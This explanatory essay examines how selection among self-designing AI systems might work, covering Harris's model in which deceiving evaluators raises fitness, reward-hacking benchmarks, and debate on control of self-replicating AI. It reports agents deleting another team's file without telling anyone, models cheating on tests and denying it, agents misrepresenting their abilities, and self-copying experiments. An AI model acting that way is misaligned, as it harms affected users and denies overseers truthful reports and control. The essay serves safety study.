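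If so, the gap may be largely a one-time gain, because a species can only once go from losing nearly everything it learns to keeping some of it. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way across this threshold, since they have to explain ideas in slow speech and cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another. But he concedes that the first 1 per cent might be worth more than the other 99. The printing press, though, seems to have brought enormous gains long after people had speech and writing, which suggests that better ways to share knowledge were still valuable.

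The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human progress accelerated because of a "resource overhang", a large reserve of learning that had previously been lost. In most animals, what an individual learns dies with it, and only changes in genes are passed on. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times per generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes. This estimate is very rough, because it treats one update to a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off.

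AI training has no comparable reserve, in Pope's view. Developers put most of their computing power into training a few large models and keep the results, rather than training millions of models from scratch, discarding everything they learn, and keeping only slight changes to the design. AI therefore lacks the cause of the human leap, so the leap gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI. Pope thinks AI systems could still produce fast progress by doing AI research, but that would be a different process, and people should judge it on evidence from AI.

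He had said that forecasters of AI progress have no reason to refer to evolution. When critics objected, he replied that he had meant two particular patterns of argument.

His description fits the training of AI models better than their use. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so a method it works out for one user is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it. Models have huge numbers of conversations every day, so the learning lost this way may be substantial. Developers already recover some of it by training new models on the best output of old ones. It is unclear how much more they could recover, but the amount would have to be enormous to match the difference between genes and culture.

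### Three routes from human history to AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish genetic, cultural and cooperative self-improvement in AI, each of which corresponds to a process in human evolution. In recent human history, most improvement came from culture and cooperation because genes change slowly. The comparison is useful because it separates gains that Yudkowsky's argument tends to combine, and because each kind may be easier or harder for AI than it was for people.

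Culture can improve an AI system even if its basic design stays the same. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess and Go by using its network to suggest moves, searching ahead to find better ones, and training the network on the results. The improved network then made the next search better. People do something similar when they write down a hard-won proof so that students can start from it.

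Cooperation works by freeing up resources. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every physics book available. Farmers who produced more than they ate made specialists possible, and some of them found ways to produce more food. AI systems could also divide up their work and use the resources they save to run more systems. But today's groups of AI agents often consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, so they gain mostly from working in parallel. Nobody knows whether deeper specialisation would bring AI the same benefits it brought people.

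Artificial researchers are much easier to add than human ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, there would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, whereas training a human researcher takes years.

AI also started with a cultural inheritance, because language models learn from centuries of human writing. That writing includes concepts such as force and gravity, which took people a very long time to develop. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If current methods can recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones, individual systems might level off near the human level once they have learned what people already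 know. Genewein and colleagues present this as an open question, and add that large groups of such systems could still go far beyond what any person can do.

New concepts also need testing against the world. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He points out that experiments on living cells take days, months or years, and that no amount of thought makes a cell grow faster. This is his strongest argument, because the delay comes from the cells and not from the mind studying them. It is much weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers and a better algorithm can speed them up.

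## What would selection favour among self-designing AI systems?

Evolution gave humans intelligence, but also traits such as fear of death and a talent for lying, because those traits helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems that design their successors would also undergo selection, because people or markets would decide which designs receive computing power. The traits of later systems would depend on what helps a design get computing power, which may differ from what its developers want.

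### Harris's tree of designs

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published a mathematical model of this process. Because an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with itself, he places designs on an endless tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might propose. A terabyte file could hold any one of about 10^(2.4 trillion) programs, so a lineage that leaves a design almost never returns to it.

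Let Qₙₘ be the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor. The fitness of program m, fₘ, is the amount of computing power that people give to its successors. If yₘ(t) is the number of copies of m in generation t, then:

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

The sum runs over every program m. People control f, since they can refuse to run a successor, but each program's code determines Q.

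To compare lineages, Harris defines the lineage exponent, g, as the long-run growth factor of a program's line of descendants. If one copy of a program has Z(s) descendants after s generations, g is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. In each generation, the lineage grows by a factor equal to the average fitness of its members, so g is the geometric mean of those averages.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2:

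| Generations | Descendants of A | Descendants of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 115 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 6,650 | 1,048,576 |

Suppose program A is fitter than program B, but A's exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2, where the exponent measures how fast a program's lineage grows in the long run. B's descendants will eventually take over. A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the program's own. Branches whose exponents have dropped may do well for a while, but their share of the population eventually shrinks to zero. The Huxley-Gödel Machine relies on a similar idea when it judges agents by their clades (an agent and all its descendants).

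### Why fitness need not rise

If F is the population's mean fitness, its change over one generation is:

ΔF = Var(f) / F + D

The first term is the effect of selection, and it is never negative. D is the average difference in fitness between successors and their parents, the programs that proposed them. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection alone raises the mean by 0.5. If successors are on average 0.6 less fit than their parents, mean fitness falls by 0.1. Without mutation, D is zero, and the statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that mean fitness cannot fall in that case. Programs that completely redesign their successors can make D a large positive or negative number.

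In an extreme case, each program proposes a single successor half as fit as itself. Fitness then falls towards zero, because selection has no alternatives to act on.

Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η of proposing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and proposes only more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches f*, the highest value that reachable programs attain or come arbitrarily close to.

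To see why, suppose f* is 10 and η is 0.1. Locked copies with fitness above 9.5 multiply by more than 9.5 each generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 9.5. Members with a fitness of 9.5 or less leave at most 9.5 successors each. Any fitter members are unlocked, and at least a tenth of their successors join the locked group, so each adds at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the rest. The locked group therefore takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, so the mean fitness must approach 10.

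A weaker condition, that every program has a probability η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself, still allows mean fitness to oscillate forever.

A developer could approximate η-locking by reserving some computing power for unchanged copies of every design. But locked copies design nothing new, and in the model they eventually make up nearly the whole population. Fitness therefore reaches its maximum only as self-design almost stops, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes.

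The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit, because each new design may be so much fitter than earlier designs that its successors outnumber all the rest. With η at 0.1, nearly 90 per cent of those successors can be worthless even while mean fitness grows without limit. Even if the share of bad designs shrinks, it may still be too large if a single bad design could cause a catastrophe.

### When deceiving the evaluator pays

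An AI system might earn some of its computing power by misleading the people who judge it. Harris assumes that capability and deception contribute separately to fitness and that programs pass them on independently:

f = f_C + f_D

Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 to fitness and deception up to 2. Under η-locking, mean fitness approaches 10, so nearly all members of the population must come close to the maximum on both. An equally capable but honest lineage has a fitness of 8. If the two lineages start out equally common, the deceptive one outnumbers the honest one by about 87 to one after 20 generations. This can happen without any program intending it, as long as evaluators give more computing power to designs that mislead them.

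If evaluators shut down a deceptive program whenever they catch it, and they catch it with probability p, its expected fitness is 10(1 − p). This is lower than the honest program's fitness of 8 if p is above 0.2. But a deceptive program that they catch only 10 per cent of the time has an expected fitness of 9 and still beats the honest one. Detection therefore selects against deception that is easy to detect and in favour of deception that is harder to detect.

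Programs in the model cannot communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to people or other programs. The tree also rules out merging two codebases or reusing part of an earlier system, which developers routinely do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other, but it also leaves out the companies that decide which AI systems to deploy, as well as coordination between AI systems.

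Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. He accepts that AI systems would still exploit flaws in the tests, but expects this approach to select less for deceiving people.

### Gaming objective tests

Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success without doing the intended job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of its 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

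OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. These models came out within a week of one another, so age alone does not explain the differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating.

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when a search runs many candidates and keeps the best scorers. If each run independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 500 runs will cheat. If cheating earns a top score, the search will select that run. Gong and colleagues describe how the behaviour could then become heritable. A coding agent might find a way around a permission check, receive a high score and store the trick as a reusable skill. A later model trained on the agent's work may learn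 the same shortcut, even if someone has since deleted the stored skill.

Other evaluators have found the same problem. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that cheating on agent tests may become a bigger threat as more capable models find new ways to cheat. NIST describes one form in which the agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have. Its examples include cheating on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test used for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

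Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This weakens Harris's remedy because, if people check for cheating partly by questioning the system, a false answer helps it keep its score, so deceiving people again increases its fitness.

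Replacing human judges with AI ones automates a test but doesn't make it objective. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which the order or style of the answers affected AI judges' decisions. If developers revise a judge using work that it previously selected, its blind spots may get worse.

Agents can learn to exploit evaluations that rely on judgement. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In another study the paper cites, training agents to win an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully. Both findings support Harris's worry about rewarding whatever impresses a judge. Objective tests avoid that problem, but only to the extent that they measure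 the whole task and the agent cannot tamper with them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In lecture slides, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may come to dominate AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies even if nobody intends it.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in fitness. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has made dogs friendlier. Selection tends to produce selfishness when organisms reproduce on their own and compete for the means to do so. Even then, they may evolve to help relatives or partners who return the favour. When a breeder decides which animals reproduce, the breeder's preferred traits spread, and these may include obedience.

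Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and is most Darwinian when many small, undirected changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

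Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in an April 2026 *PNAS* paper. According to the abstract in The Living Library, selfish replication in open "ecosystems" reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. They also doubt that human "breeders" will stay in control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems escape.

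In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player but no harder to control. The example shows that skill alone does not create a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to resist control. Müller and his co-authors make a good case that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able to escape, but a weaker case that it will make them try to.

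They also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and Boudry quotes Müller and his co-authors as writing that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares it to medieval crop breeding, which many farmers did without a central plan. The farmers' differing preferences pulled the crops in different directions, and similar differences among AI users make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards the same dangerous type. If some users breed AI for cyberattacks, Boudry attributes the harm to human intentions, which matters for assigning blame but doesn't reduce the harm to victims.

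In July 2026, *PNAS* published Boudry's criticism and a reply by Müller and colleagues, who argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so rare catastrophic failures may escape testing. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a billion uses a day, that would be 300,000 failures daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. However, a hidden fault in a dog affects one household, but one in an AI model could affect far more people because a company may run millions of copies.

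The reply argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because their survival doesn't depend on whether anyone believes them. He also points out that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception seems to reduce their fitness. He may be right about models already deployed. But while developers are choosing which version to keep, a version's survival can depend on what they believe about it. Harris's result requires only that dependence, so it can apply even to a version with no desire to deceive.

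Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. An agent that copies itself exactly produces no variants, so it cannot evolve however far it spreads. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves this way. Evolution could begin if the agents also rewrote their own instructions or code and passed on the changes.

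Boudry expects even wild AI to lead to an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction. He thinks AI would differ because loyal AI systems could help hunt down the wild ones. This assumes that the loyal systems are as capable as the wild ones and remain loyal.

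### Proposals for controlling AI reproduction

Müller and his co-authors want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control, because any weaker control would select for systems that evade it. Suppose people delete 90 per cent of the copies of a self-replicating agent each day, but only 50 per cent of the copies of a rare variant. The variant becomes five times as common relative to the ordinary agent every day. If it starts as one copy in a million, it will outnumber the ordinary agent within nine days. Partial control is still useful if it is fast enough to remove every copy before a resistant variant appears.

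They also propose treating model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot apply such ideas without measurable thresholds. They would assess whether an AI system can:

- create new instances of itself;
- preserve changes to its instructions, memory or code;
- generate variants;
- undergo selection, for example through test scores or profits;
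- act on its surroundings through the internet, cloud computers or robots.

They would also forbid systems from obtaining cloud computing on their own and require developers to record each system's ancestry. These records could help investigators find every descendant of a faulty version. The letter does not give numerical thresholds for the five properties, so regulators would still have to decide how much evolvability to allow.

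Boudry thinks the danger is further off but still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He objects to justifying the ban by the precautionary principle, because delaying a useful technology can also cause deaths. This objection is much weaker against the ban than against a general halt, because the ban would leave most uses of AI untouched.

### Would a capability ceiling protect people?

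Diminishing returns or a hard ceiling would make AI safer only if AI systems levelled off before they could do serious harm. A ceiling well above human level would be too high to protect people.

A ceiling near human level might also be too high. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. AI systems no cleverer than people could also run in enormous numbers and share what each one learned. Slow improvement offers a clearer benefit than a ceiling, because it gives developers more time to test each version and respond to what they find.

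Harris's additive model also implies that a ceiling on capability could make deception matter more. Suppose one version adds 1 to fitness through greater capability and its rival adds 0.5 through deception. The more capable version wins, but if capability is near its limit and can add at most 0.1, the deceptive version wins instead.

Objective tests can have the same problem. Suppose 5 of the 100 tasks in a test are impossible because of mistakes in the scoring program. An honest agent can then score at most 95, but one that tampers with the program can score 100. While honest agents score about 60, an agent can still win by programming better, but once they all score 95, only cheating can raise the score.

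### Do safe behaviours survive selection for capability?

Fish that live in dark caves often become blind over many generations, partly because eye damage no longer puts them at a disadvantage. A safety trait that does not affect an AI system's score may also decay. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the trait and nobody repairs it, the trait has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 updates.

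Selection can remove a trait much faster if the trait is correlated with something selection penalises. Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated this with populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each agent paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it produced. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that ran out of money.

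At first, the agents used about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent went bankrupt in the fifth round. After 25 rounds, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that wrote out more of their working were more often right, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy, even though nothing in the market penalised correct answers. In Lande's equation, accuracy had a β of zero but a positive covariance with the number of tokens.

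In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, but this could have been due to chance. Selection therefore caused the collapse in the first market, not a tendency for altered instructions to get worse. The agents could not have planned the collapse, because they did not know the payment rules and received no feedback.

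The experiment shows how a market can eliminate a valuable trait that it does not pay for, although accuracy at arithmetic is not a safety trait and the researchers deliberately chose two traits they knew to be linked. Checking permissions and asking for confirmation also use tokens and time, so selection for cheap, fast agents might remove them too. But if careful agents completed more tasks, selection for capability would make agents more careful.

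Developers can change what selection favours by including safety in the selection rule. Gong and colleagues suggest rejecting updates that fail security checks, however well they score on the task. This is stricter than adding a safety score to the capability score, which would let a large gain in capability outweigh a loss of safety. But selection then also favours systems that pass the checks without being safe, so developers also need independent safety tests that play no part in choosing which versions to keep. If a lineage keeps passing the checks but does worse on the independent tests, it has probably evolved to pass the checks without becoming safer.
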